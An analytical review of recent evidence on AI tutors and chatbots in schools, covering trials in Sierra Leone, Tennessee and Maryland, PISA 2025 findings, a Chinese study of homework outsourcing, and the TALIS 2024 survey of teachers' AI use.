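Google asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks, and classes averaged about 15. Some classes logged more than 24 hours. The timetable had only three hours of mathematics a week, or 24 in total, so those classes probably got extra mathematics along with the AI.

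Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations on a test taken without it. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. That figure is large for a two-month trial mainly because students in low- and middle-income countries typically progress slowly. The conversion implies that they gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

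Stronger students benefited most. By the published estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading, little experience with computers and low motivation limited the weaker students' gains. They say they want weaker students to benefit most, and that better models alone will not achieve this.

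Google had an interest in the outcome. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, led the research collaboration and announced the results in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). Google.org, the company's charitable arm, and the Gates Foundation helped pay for the trial, and a member of the Google team led the writing of the report.

The trial had good safeguards, however. Fab AI, which works on technology for the children who learn least, led the evaluation. Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar, who wrote *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement*, registered the design publicly. The consultancy Oxford MeasurEd wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. These safeguards make the 0.26 more trustworthy than most figures that companies publish about their own products.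 The trial is also the first of several that Google is running in different countries, and the later ones will show whether the company publishes disappointing results as quickly.

The comparison classes did not do the same paired lessons without Gemini, so the trial tested Gemini and the changes to lessons together. Some of the gain may have come from the pair work, the more careful planning or the novelty of having a computer in the room. Teachers also said they had learned new ways to explain familiar topics from using Gemini, which would help their students even if the students' own conversations with it did little. Google and Fab AI accept that the intervention was not a "technological fix" and say the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

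Based on the chat records, students appear to have used the tutor as its designers intended. Conversations aimed at building understanding or skill accounted for about 91% of messages, and those aimed at getting direct answers for only 5%. However, another Gemini model classified the conversations, and because students shared devices, the researchers could not check whether those who had better conversations learned more.

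### Khanmigo in Tennessee

In August 2026, Oreopoulos and Low reported a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, providing the evaluation that Gašević and Yan had found missing.

The students were behind in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes with a teacher, in groups of about four to eight. In randomly chosen grades at each school, students spent this time on Khan Academy exercises matched to their level. Khanmigo, an AI tutor instructed to give hints and ask questions but not supply answers, was one click away. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

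Schools often shortened or cancelled sessions, and students who caught up left the remedial classes. Khan Academy practice averaged about half an hour a week across all students in the chosen grades. In the second year, it came to about 11 hours per student before the tests.

The outcome measure was MAP, a standardised test the district gives all its students three times a year. The chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year than the others. The estimate was only 0.02 for the first year, when the true difference could easily have been zero, and 0.08 for the second.

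No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial cannot show directly what the AI added. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared the results with an earlier, non-randomized study of Khan Academy without AI. Ten hours of practice in Tennessee produced a gain of about 0.07 standard deviations. The earlier study implies a gain of about 0.05 for ten hours in an average classroom, and 0.09 in the classrooms that turned practice into new skills most efficiently. The Tennessee students could have made the same progress without Khanmigo, though some may have benefited from it.

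Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a higher figure. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he stresses that his organisation did not design or run the study, and focuses on a gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation in the second year. That calculation attributes the whole gain to students who were still in the remedial classes, so 0.14 is too high if those who had left kept some of the benefit. The figure also measures the effect of the entire programme, most of which was ordinary practice.

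Students made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Nearly all (96%) tried it at least once, but in the second year the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Even when they made a mistake in an exercise, the typical student asked for help only 17% of the time.

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
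| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", requests for the answer and similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages | 9.3% |

The off-task messages included a request for an essay on the history of pizza. The bare answers are harder to judge, because a student who types "60" when the tutor asks for an angle may be making no effort, or may be taking part in Socratic tutoring as intended.

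A keen student may treat Khanmigo as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start helping without waiting for a student to ask, but the redesign came too late for this trial.

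Low use is a common problem with educational software. In a Stanford study described by LA School Report, students averaged two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, although schools expected two 30-minute sessions. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that students in Arizona used a tutor called Goblins more. About half of 6,000 middle school students solved at least two problems a week with it, perhaps because they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all, but this may be because they were more motivated.

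Requiring students to use a tutor would avoid the problem of take-up. Oreopoulos and colleagues tried this in a short companion experiment in the same district, in which some students had to consult the AI after a mistake. FutureEd reports that students who combined AI help with repeated practice until they had mastered the skill scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later than those who used conventional software. Oreopoulos and Low describe the effects as small and imprecise, so they are only a hint that AI can add something when students use it.

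### A course chatbot at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland tested its own chatbot before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, followed 2,379 undergraduates in the autumn of 2025. Their 30 instructors, who taught subjects from English to biology, had volunteered. The researchers matched instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of them to add the chatbot to their course pages.

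The Virtual Study Assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using materials that the instructor had selected. Instructors could choose a tutor mode that guided students towards an answer, but the assistant answered directly by default, and only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term. Students were not required to use the assistant. About 15% of those with access used it at least once, and around 40% of those users had only one session, according to *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026).

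Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the chatbot. Across all courses the gap was 0.29, which is statistically significant only at a looser threshold than the usual one. Students in courses with the chatbot also visited the course website on fewer days, and their participation in its quizzes, discussions and assignments was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college.

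Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the chatbot displacing activities that would have taught students more. Almost three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Users were also more likely than non-users to report asking their instructor fewer questions. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, the October 2026 working paper, states in its abstract that an AI tutor "may displace" existing learning activities. The abstract of the conference version uses the more cautious "may reduce".

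Displacement among users cannot explain a loss this large. If the other 85% of students were unaffected, the users would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 divided by 0.15) to lower the overall average by 0.37. That would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, and many of these users had opened the chatbot only once. Bartanen, an education professor, would have expected no detectable effect from so little use and thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

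Any real effect must therefore have reached students who never used the tool. The blogger L O L G O P (2026) writes in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that non-users' grades fell too, and that an official chatbot may have made AI seem more acceptable in general. Students might then have done more of their coursework with ChatGPT, which both groups could use. But copying from ChatGPT should raise homework marks, as it raised practice marks in Türkiye, and homework marks at Maryland stayed the same or fell. The Maryland result therefore doesn't fit the pattern the OECD warned about, in which students produce better work without learning more.

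Chance and differences in marking may better explain the results. Each group had only 15 instructors, so random assignment may not have evened out the differences between them. A few strict markers in the chatbot group could noticeably lower its grades, and participation in quizzes and discussions depends on how many of them an instructor sets. A common exam, marked by people who did not know which students had the chatbot, would have measured learning much better.

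Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who co-wrote the paper, is cautious about it too. "We don't have clear findings from the study," she told Inside Higher Ed (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has delayed making the chatbot more widely available while it works out how to support its use.

### Why the results point in different directions

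| | Nigeria | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Microsoft Copilot | Gemini in Guided Learning mode | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Chatbot with course materials |
| Who directed its use | Teacher | Teacher | Student, in supervised sessions | Student |
| Actual use | Six weeks of after-school classes | About 15 hours in eight weeks | About 11 hours of practice in the second year, with few messages to the tutor | 15% of students tried it |
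| Comparison group | No extra classes | Usual lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses |
| Outcome | English test | Mathematics test | District mathematics test | Course grades |
| AI available during the assessment | No | No | No | Possible for coursework |
| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.29 to −0.37 |

The results in the table may well mean that AI helps when teachers direct its use and does nothing, or does harm, when students are left to themselves. The Turkish trial fits this explanation, since pupils who were free to ask for answers mostly did so. But the four trials also differ in several other ways that would produce much the same ranking.

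An hour of Gemini in Sierra Leone was associated with about twice the gain of an hour of Khan Academy in Tennessee. Better supervision and weaker ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone could both help explain the difference. Qualified teachers are scarce there, while the Tennessee students already had small groups and often adaptive software. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research in which practice software helped most when it replaced especially weak teaching.

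The tests also differed. Half the questions on the Sierra Leone test covered topics that classes had studied during the trial, and tests close to the lessons usually show larger effects than broad ones such as MAP. Course grades at Maryland depended partly on whether students handed in their work. Novelty could also matter, since teachers in Sierra Leone reported students rushing to class for Gemini, and eight weeks may be too short for that excitement to fade.

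Low take-up probably explains why the tutor didn't help in Tennessee, but it can't explain why grades fell at Maryland, because a tool that students ignore should leave their grades unchanged. The Maryland data don't contain a convincing explanation for the drop.

The results do count against two other simple explanations. A better model did not produce better outcomes in Maryland, where the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, than in Nigeria, where Copilot ran on the older GPT-4. Whether a company had designed the tool for teaching also mattered little. Students gained 0.23 standard deviations in a programme built around a general-purpose chatbot, while Khanmigo, which was instructed to withhold answers, added nothing that Oreopoulos and Low could detect. The OECD's advice to prefer educational tools leaves out how much depends on what happens in the lesson.

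It is also unclear whether any of the gains lasted. Oreopoulos and Low looked for the first year's gain in the following autumn's scores and did not find it, but the gain had been so small that they would probably have missed it even if it had lasted.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and mathematics classes over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes with technical support from the researchers, and students with these tools did better in supervised exams. This makes it hard to generalize from the Maryland result to AI tutoring in universities as a whole. Most Maryland instructors left the chatbot on its default setting, whereas these instructors tailored their tools to a particular class and changed them as students responded. A direct test of the teacher's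 contribution would randomly assign some instructors to design their own tool and others to use a ready-made one.

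## The PISA 2025 results and the Chinese homework study

In the trials described so far, researchers or teachers chose the tool, and often the lessons too. Most students choose their own chatbot and use it at home without supervision. Two large datasets from 2026 cover that kind of use: the OECD's latest PISA test, and a study of homework in one Chinese county that reports much larger learning losses than any of the trials found.

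### What PISA can show about AI

PISA tests whether 15-year-olds can apply what they know to real-world problems. They don't revise for it, and the results don't affect their grades. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test, which focused on science, and the OECD published the results on 8 September 2026. The OECD asked about chatbots for the first time in this round, because hardly any student had used one at the time of the previous round in 2022.

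Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD (2026) equates with about a year and a half of learning. Chatbots can't be the main reason, because about half of that fall had happened by 2022. Schleicher (2026) adds in *PISA 2025* that most of the decline had already shown up in an earlier reading test of 9- and 10-year-olds. The OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025* points out that a PISA score also reflects everything a student has learned by age 15. National averages therefore reveal little about AI, and the OECD's findings on it come from comparing students who use chatbots with students who don't.

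In the questionnaire, students reported how often they used chatbots for four purposes: to summarise a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic, to draft text for written assignments, and "to help me learn". The last was the most common, and according to the OECD, an average of 46% of students in OECD countries use a chatbot this way at least weekly. Another 14% never or almost never use AI for any of the four purposes, though that figure is almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Viet Nam. Fewer than one in five students use AI almost every day.

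### Science scores by type of use

Students who said they never or almost never drafted assignments with AI averaged 509 points in science, compared with 481 for those who did so every day or almost every day. Both figures account for family background and come from a Bloomberg story, which The Star ran as *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*. By the OECD's rule of thumb, 20 points is about a year of learning, so the 28-point gap is about 1.4 years. Across three tasks (summarising, researching and drafting), students who don't use AI score about 20 points higher on average than those who do, a gap of about one year.

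However, the gap doesn't grow steadily with use. *Student school life and beyond*, the OECD chapter with the AI results, reports that students who used AI for summaries or research between once a month and twice a week did better than both daily users and students who used it once or twice a year. Having a chatbot summarise two texts a year wouldn't set a student back months in science, so the students who do this must differ in some other way from those who never do it. The same is probably true of daily users.

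The results for "to help me learn" are more favourable to AI. The OECD writes that weekly users perform at a similar level to non-users after allowing for family background, and that daily and occasional users score lower than non-users. Bloomberg, however, reported that weekly users outperformed everyone, including students who never used AI. Both probably describe the same averages. Peoples Gazette's *Students who don't use AI for schoolwork getting good grades than peers* (2026) puts weekly users at around 500 points. If non-users scored a few points lower, a journalist could call the difference a lead while the OECD called it a similar level. The OECD's wording is safer because the students chose their own habits, so small differences between the groups mean very little.

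Students may also have meant different things by "to help me learn". One might ask a chatbot to test her on photosynthesis, while another might paste in his homework and feel he was learning from the answers.

### Lessons in judging what AI writes

Among students who use AI daily, those whose teachers regularly ask them to assess the quality of AI-generated information score 13 points higher in science, according to Bloomberg. By the OECD's rule, that is about two-thirds of a year of learning. The OECD also reports that students who have such lessons and use AI to learn at least weekly do slightly better than students who don't use AI.

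About six in ten students said they had done this kind of task in school, and roughly a third of all students did it often or very often. Students from poorer families were less likely to get the chance, and the OECD warns of a new divide between rich and poor.

That difference also weakens the finding. In a footnote, the OECD reports that, on average, assessing AI-generated content is not associated with science scores after accounting for the backgrounds of students and their schools. The 13 points may therefore mostly reflect which students get these lessons. In the same footnote, the OECD reports that tasks in which students judge online information in general are associated with higher science scores. PISA offers little evidence that teaching children to check what a chatbot tells them raises their science results, though there are good reasons to teach it.

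### Why the gap may not be AI's doing

Two hypothetical boys, Jonas and Emil, have parents with similar jobs and incomes. Jonas finds writing hard, so he gets a chatbot to draft most of his assignments. Emil writes easily and doesn't use one. Jonas scores lower in science, partly because he reads the questions less well, and he would have scored lower before chatbots existed. Adjusting for family background doesn't change this gap, because the boys have the same background. A score from before Jonas started using AI would help show whether the gap was already there, but PISA tests each student only once.

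Family background is an especially weak control here, because students who use no AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones. Wealth therefore probably doesn't explain the gap in scores. The more obvious explanation is the one in the example, and Schleicher says that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI.

Differences between countries support the same conclusion. Students who regularly used AI to draft assignments scored 29 points lower than those who didn't in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao. Chatbots draft essays in much the same way in all four places, so these opposite results probably have more to do with which students use AI and what their schools ask of them.

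The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the students could have used it for at most about three years. If AI had caused the whole 28-point gap, daily users would have lost about half the science they could have learned in that time because they used AI to draft written assignments, often unrelated to science. AI may well account for some of the gap, but PISA can't show how much.

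### What the OECD concluded, and its critics

The OECD cautions in its chapter that the results do not necessarily imply that AI lowers science performance and may reflect a mix of who uses AI and how. Schleicher is blunter in his commentary, calling the PISA data "at best" a mixed bag and concluding that generative AI can support learning under certain conditions "yet frequently fails to do so in practice". PISA alone can't support that last claim, and he relies on the OECD's January report for it. He wants teachers and students to use AI with caution until there is stronger evidence of benefits.

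Schleicher also compares AI in schools to a vaccine, which few governments would give to millions of children without clinical trials. The comparison is a fair criticism of a ministry that buys chatbots for every classroom, but it fits the use that PISA measured less well, since many students took up chatbots on their own.

In the OECD's *Foreword* to the results, Schleicher writes that people get fit by doing sports rather than watching them, and that AI should be "a scaffold, not a crutch". Much of the press coverage quoted these lines. They express a reasonable theory of learning, but the PISA questionnaire did not measure how hard students worked with or without a chatbot.

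Spanish academics made some of the same objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*. María del Mar Sánchez Vera, who researches educational technology, said that the AI questions were very general and relied on students' own reports. The questions did not distinguish a student who checks a model for errors under a teacher's guidance from one who has a chatbot do the homework. She concluded that nobody can claim from these data that AI contributes to poorer performance.

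Tatiana Íñiguez Berrozpe, a sociologist at the University of Zaragoza, argued that neither phones nor AI could explain Spain's fall in reading, because students from better-off families lost 33 points and the most disadvantaged only 15. But better-off students use AI more heavily, according to OECD data, which weakens her argument about AI. The timing of the decline is a stronger reason to doubt that AI caused it. Schleicher told reporters that the pandemic was not a compelling explanation because the decline in reading began much earlier, according to K-12 Dive, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots.

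### Thirty months of homework in a Chinese county

To find out whether Jonas's chatbot is holding him back, researchers would need his marks from before and after he started using it. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses such records for 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18. David Strömberg is an economist at Stockholm University, and Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu are at the University of Hong Kong. They released the paper in June 2026, and it reached a wide audience after The Economist published charts from it.

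The students attended nine schools in a county of more than a million people in central China, where income per person is a little under $6,000 a year. The local education bureau supplied their marks in monthly closed-book exams and in weekly homework, for up to 30 months. Students collected and submitted their homework online, so the bureau also knew how long each assignment took. In June 2025 the bureau asked students when they had first used generative AI, and teachers told them to check the registration date in their apps. The share who reported using it had risen from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80%. The most popular tools were Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

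Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences rather than a randomised trial, since nobody assigned students to use AI. This method compares the change in AI users' marks with the change in other students' marks over the same months. Suppose Mei starts using a chatbot in March, and her exam average falls from 100 in February to 82 in September. Over the same period, the average for students who never used AI rises from 100 to 102, perhaps because the September exam was easier. If Mei's marks had changed like theirs, she would have averaged 102 in September, so the method attributes the 20-point difference to AI.

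The comparison removes the effect of any fixed difference between students, such as ability or parents' education, which PISA could not do. It assumes that users' marks would have followed the same path as non-users' marks without AI. Nobody can test this directly, but before the future users started using AI, their marks moved almost exactly in step with those of students who never did, and were on average only about 0.2% higher.

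### Better homework and worse exams

The table gives the estimated effects as percentages of the average mark of students not using AI.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Homework marks, 6 to 10 months after starting | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment, 6 to 10 months after starting | −19 minutes (from 64 to 45) |
| Monthly exams, 6 to 10 months after starting | −20% |
| Entrance exams, average for all users | −7% |
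| College entrance exam, two or more years after starting | −18% |
| Senior high school entrance exam, two or more years after starting | −24% |

This is the pattern the OECD warned about in January, observed in ordinary schools and over a much longer period than any trial had covered. Exam marks fell only slightly in the first month and were lowest after about six months. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students needed time to work out how to use the chatbots for homework, and that gaps in their knowledge then built up.

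The most quoted figures are the losses of 18% and 24% in the entrance exams, but they apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years before. Few students had, because use was low throughout 2023. The average loss for all users was 5% to 7%, depending on the method. The entrance exam estimates are also less reliable than those for the monthly exams, because students sit each entrance exam once and the researchers had to use marks from a different exam as the baseline.

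The 20% fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 8%. The fall is this large in standard deviations partly because averaging marks over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread between students. In mathematics alone, scores fell 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations, which would still move that student to the bottom fifth.

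Strömberg and colleagues describe their result as similar in size to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial. The two losses are similar as percentages of the average mark, but in standard deviations the Chinese loss in mathematics is about four times as large as the Turkish one.

The average loss was larger in some subjects, and for some students, than for others:

- Politics, geography and history suffered most (27% on average), and Chinese least (9%).
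- Junior high school students lost 24% and senior high school students 17%. Teachers said the older students had more supervised work and tighter limits on AI.
- The third of students with the best marks beforehand lost 24%, and the weakest third 16%.
- Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

The results by subject are useful because most trials have tested mathematics, programming or a foreign language, and may have missed the subjects where copying harms learning most.

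### Who was copying?

The researchers could not see what students typed, so they inferred it from how long students took. Students who didn't use AI hardly ever finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months did. They got high homework marks, close to what Chinese chatbots score on similar questions, but very low exam marks. Strömberg and colleagues call this homework outsourcing.

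AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment got better homework marks than non-users who took equally long, though they had not been stronger students beforehand. Their exam marks were about the same as the non-users', so they had learned no more, although The Economist suggested that AI can make learning more productive for those who use it intelligently. The result also doesn't show that AI is harmless for any student who puts in the time, because these students chose to keep working. Strömberg and colleagues warn that making other students spend longer on homework might not help if they don't know how to learn with a chatbot.

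Very long homework sessions almost disappeared. The essay *The 50 Percent Problem* reports that, according to Strömberg, only four students ever spent over 65 minutes on an assignment after more than five months of AI use.

The essay also exaggerates elsewhere. It states that half of all students had handed over their homework entirely, but the paper's figure covers only students who had used AI for more than five months. It also treats the losses in the entrance exams as a fall in "overall student performance". Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam mark by 9.9% by June 2025, but only 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024.

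Even so, one would expect schools to notice a fall of 9.9%. The researchers suggest that each teacher sees only one subject, where a student's marks often fluctuate, and that students and parents may not connect a slow decline with the chatbot.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, calls the study careful and rigorous but finds the effect "extraordinarily large" by the standards of education research. He also suggests that something else may have both lowered students' marks and led them to use AI. For example, in parts of China many parents move away for work, and their children's marks tend to drop. A child left with grandparents might turn to a chatbot for help.

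Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events would also have affected students who weren't using AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when most students weren't. But only five non-users in the whole sample had a fall of more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that other shocks can explain only a small part of the result, which seems right.

The size of the damage is harder to explain, given how little time students saved. They spent 42 to 44 hours a week on lessons and homework, and AI saved them between two and three. The researchers argue that homework is unusually valuable because it makes students recall and apply what they have learned, and that students who copy at the weekend probably copy on weekdays too. Both explanations are plausible, but neither obviously accounts for an effect of 1.4 standard deviations.

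The starting dates raise a more serious puzzle. Strömberg and colleagues follow one group of students who said they first used generative AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They estimate losses of about 25% for the earliest users by early 2023. It is unclear what these students could have been using for homework. OpenAI's models were banned in mainland China, although some students got around the ban, and Doubao did not launch until August 2023. The researchers argue that if students gave too early a date, the effect would only appear more slowly. But then the earliest group should have shown almost no loss in its first few months, and instead it showed the largest loss.

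This matters most for two of the paper's claims. The 18% and 24% losses come from students who said they had started by June 2023, before Doubao existed. The researchers also report that the loss after five months of use shrank from 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, and suggest that students or teachers were adapting. If the early figures are wrong, there may have been no improvement. The estimates are more believable for 2024 and 2025, when most students started and good Chinese chatbots were free.

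The PISA results help show whether the effect could be this large elsewhere. If the 46% of students in OECD countries who use AI weekly to help them learn had each lost 0.84 standard deviations in science, or about 84 PISA points, the average score would have dropped by nearly 40 points between 2022 and 2025. It dropped by 3, which the OECD counts as stable. The comparison is loose because PISA tests broader skills than a monthly exam, and many of these students had probably used AI for only a short time. But a loss as large as the one in the Chinese study would be hard to overlook, and it is very unlikely to have happened across the OECD.

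The direction of the Chinese result is easier to believe than its size, because it matches the Turkish trial and evidence from American colleges. Many colleges let new students practise mathematics in an online program called ALEKS and then retake a placement test. Before ChatGPT, that practice generally helped. Afterwards, students got more word problems right in unsupervised practice but did substantially worse on the same kinds of problem in a supervised test, according to FutureEd. They also spent much less time on word problems in the placement test when it was unsupervised, but took as long as students had before ChatGPT when it was supervised.

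## Teachers' use of AI and their concerns in the TALIS 2024 survey

In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, students learned more with AI when teachers planned the lessons and guided its use. The OECD would like to see this kind of teaching elsewhere, but it requires teachers who know what the tools can do. The best international evidence on teachers' use of AI is the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS). In the 2024 survey, about a third of teachers said they had used AI for teaching in the past year.

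### How the survey worked

The OECD ran TALIS in 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2024, and added questions about AI in 2024. About 280,000 teachers and school heads in 55 education systems took part that year. Most of these systems are countries, but a few are regions or cities such as Shanghai. Belgium counts three times because its Flemish and French communities also have their own results.

According to an OECD press release, each country drew about 200 schools at random, then 20 teachers from each school. A random sample is much better than an open online survey, which teachers who like AI may be more likely to answer. The main results are for lower secondary teachers, whose pupils are mostly aged about 11 to 15. Fifteen education systems also surveyed primary teachers, and eight surveyed upper secondary teachers.

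The OECD average in *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025) gives each of 27 countries the same weight, so Iceland counts as much as the United States. It leaves out the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the Canadian province of Alberta, where too few teachers or schools responded.

The OECD published the first results on 7 October 2025 and used them again in the *Digital Education Outlook* three months later.

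### How many teachers use AI

On average, 36% of teachers told the OECD that they had used AI in their teaching, or to help students learn, during the previous 12 months. The share was about 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, 66% in Australia and 55% in Chile, but only 27% in Finland, under 20% in Japan and 14% in France.

*How are teachers in Europe using AI in the classroom* (Yanatma, 2025) puts the figure for the European Union at 32%. The EU figure is lower partly because it gives more weight to countries with more teachers, and use was low in two of the largest, France and Italy (25%).

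How much a country's teachers use AI doesn't indicate how good its school system is. Singapore and Japan have both long been near the top of the PISA rankings, yet teachers in Singapore were about four times as likely to have used AI as those in Japan. Ruochen Li, who manages TALIS at the OECD, told Yanatma that equipment, school firewalls, government policy and attitudes to technology could all explain the differences between countries. Li also pointed out that teachers use AI more in countries that offer more training in it, though the survey can't show whether training is the reason.

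Some sources give other figures for the OECD average. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann gives 37% in his editorial for the January report, but the report's overview chapter, the TALIS report and its country notes all give 36%, so 36% is the figure to use. *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, gives 41% "across the OECD". This is probably the average for all participating systems, including heavy users of AI outside the OECD such as Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam.

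Cormann also writes that these teachers use "generative AI", but the OECD asked about AI in general. The questionnaire defined AI as the capacity of computers to do tasks "traditionally thought to involve human intelligence", such as making predictions, suggesting decisions or generating text. That includes speech recognition and the adaptive exercise software that schools had long before ChatGPT. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal acknowledge this in the OECD overview, but argue that the tasks teachers described mostly involve generative AI. This is probably true of summaries and lesson plans, but less clear for software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises.

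### What teachers use it for

Among teachers who had used AI, an average of 68% across the OECD had used it to learn about or summarise a topic, and 64% to produce lesson plans or activities. Far fewer had used it to assess or mark students' work (26%) or to review data on students' participation and performance (25%).

Press coverage often omits the words "of those who use AI", which makes these practices sound about three times as common as they are. Yanatma published the full list for the EU. The right-hand column below shows each share multiplied by 32%, the proportion of EU teachers who had used AI.

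| Task | Share of AI users in the EU | Approximate share of all EU teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about or summarise a topic | 65% | 21% |
| Generate lesson plans or activities | 64% | 20% |
| Help students practise new skills in real-life scenarios | 49% | 16% |
| Support students with special education needs | 40% | 13% |
| Adjust the difficulty of materials to students' needs | 39% | 12% |
| Write feedback to students or messages to parents | 31% | 10% |
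| Review data on participation or performance | 29% | 9% |
| Assess or mark work | 26% | 8% |

Most of these uses are preparation, which students never see. Only about one EU teacher in six had used AI to help students practise a skill. Of the tasks listed, this is the closest to the teacher-led lessons that worked in Sierra Leone, but a teacher who used ChatGPT to write a role-play and then printed it out could also tick it.

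Confusing percentages of AI users with percentages of all teachers can also distort comparisons between countries. An article carried by SSTUWA, the state school teachers' union in Western Australia, described Australian teachers as hesitant to use AI for some tasks, because only 15% of those who use AI had marked work with it. But 66% of Australian teachers use AI, far more than the OECD average. About 10% of all Australian teachers had therefore marked work with AI, compared with an OECD average of about 9%. Australian teachers were about as likely as others to mark with AI, and more of them had used it only for other tasks.

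(The article compares Australia with an OECD average of 30% for marking, and the OECD's own press release gives 73% and 69% for the two most common tasks. These figures are all four or five points above those in the TALIS report. They may also be averages for all the participating systems.)

Primary teachers used AI less than lower secondary teachers did, and in Australia the gap was 19 percentage points. However, primary teachers who used AI were often more likely than lower secondary users to adapt materials or write feedback with it. This may be because they need topic summaries less than they need several versions of the same worksheet. Upper secondary teachers used AI more than lower secondary teachers did in half of the education systems that surveyed them.

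### What teachers think of AI

Teachers answered the questions about benefits and risks whether or not they had used AI, so these are shares of all teachers.

| Statement about AI | Teachers who agree (OECD average) |
|---|---|
| It helps teachers write or improve lesson plans | 53% |
| It enables teachers to adapt material to students' abilities | 52% |
| It helps teachers automate administrative tasks | 45% |
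| It helps teachers support students individually | 40% |
| It enables students to pass off others' work as their own | 72% |
| It makes incorrect or inappropriate recommendations | 66% |
| It amplifies biases that reinforce students' misconceptions | 42% |

In the survey, 53% of teachers agreed that AI helps with lesson plans (the OECD's text rounds this to "around 50%"), but only 36% had used AI for teaching in the past year. At least 17% therefore agreed without having used it for teaching in that time. Their answers must be based on something other than recent classroom experience, such as colleagues, the news or using a chatbot at home.

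Teachers' opinions on whether AI helps with lesson plans varied even more across countries than their use of AI did. The share who agreed that it helps was 91% in Viet Nam and 87% in the United Arab Emirates, but 31% in Denmark and Finland and 18% in France. In Singapore, 82% agreed, and 74% agreed that AI can automate administrative tasks, according to Chan in *Three-quarters of Singapore teachers use AI, more than double overseas peers*. Teachers who expect AI to help are more likely to try it, and those who try it may come to like it, so it is hard to tell from one survey whether the opinion or the use came first.

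The Education International article presents administrative work as an opportunity for AI, since it is easier to automate than other parts of teaching and 52% of teachers called it a significant source of stress, compared with 45% for classroom discipline and 31% for having too many lessons to teach. But the average teacher in the OECD spends less than three hours a week on administration, which limits how much time AI could save. It could save more in Korea, where the average is over six hours.

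The most quoted result is the concern about students passing off work as their own. In its press release, the OECD says seven in ten teachers "worry" that AI facilitates plagiarism and cheating. That goes a little beyond the survey question, because teachers agreed only that AI makes this possible. Almost anyone who has used a chatbot would accept that, and the OECD did not ask how often teachers had seen it happen or how much it bothered them.

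Teachers were also about as likely to hold this view of digital tools in general as of AI. In another part of the questionnaire, about seven in ten agreed that digital tools lead students to submit content from the internet as their own work. Copying from a website is a different problem from having a chatbot write the essay, however, because a teacher can often find the website.

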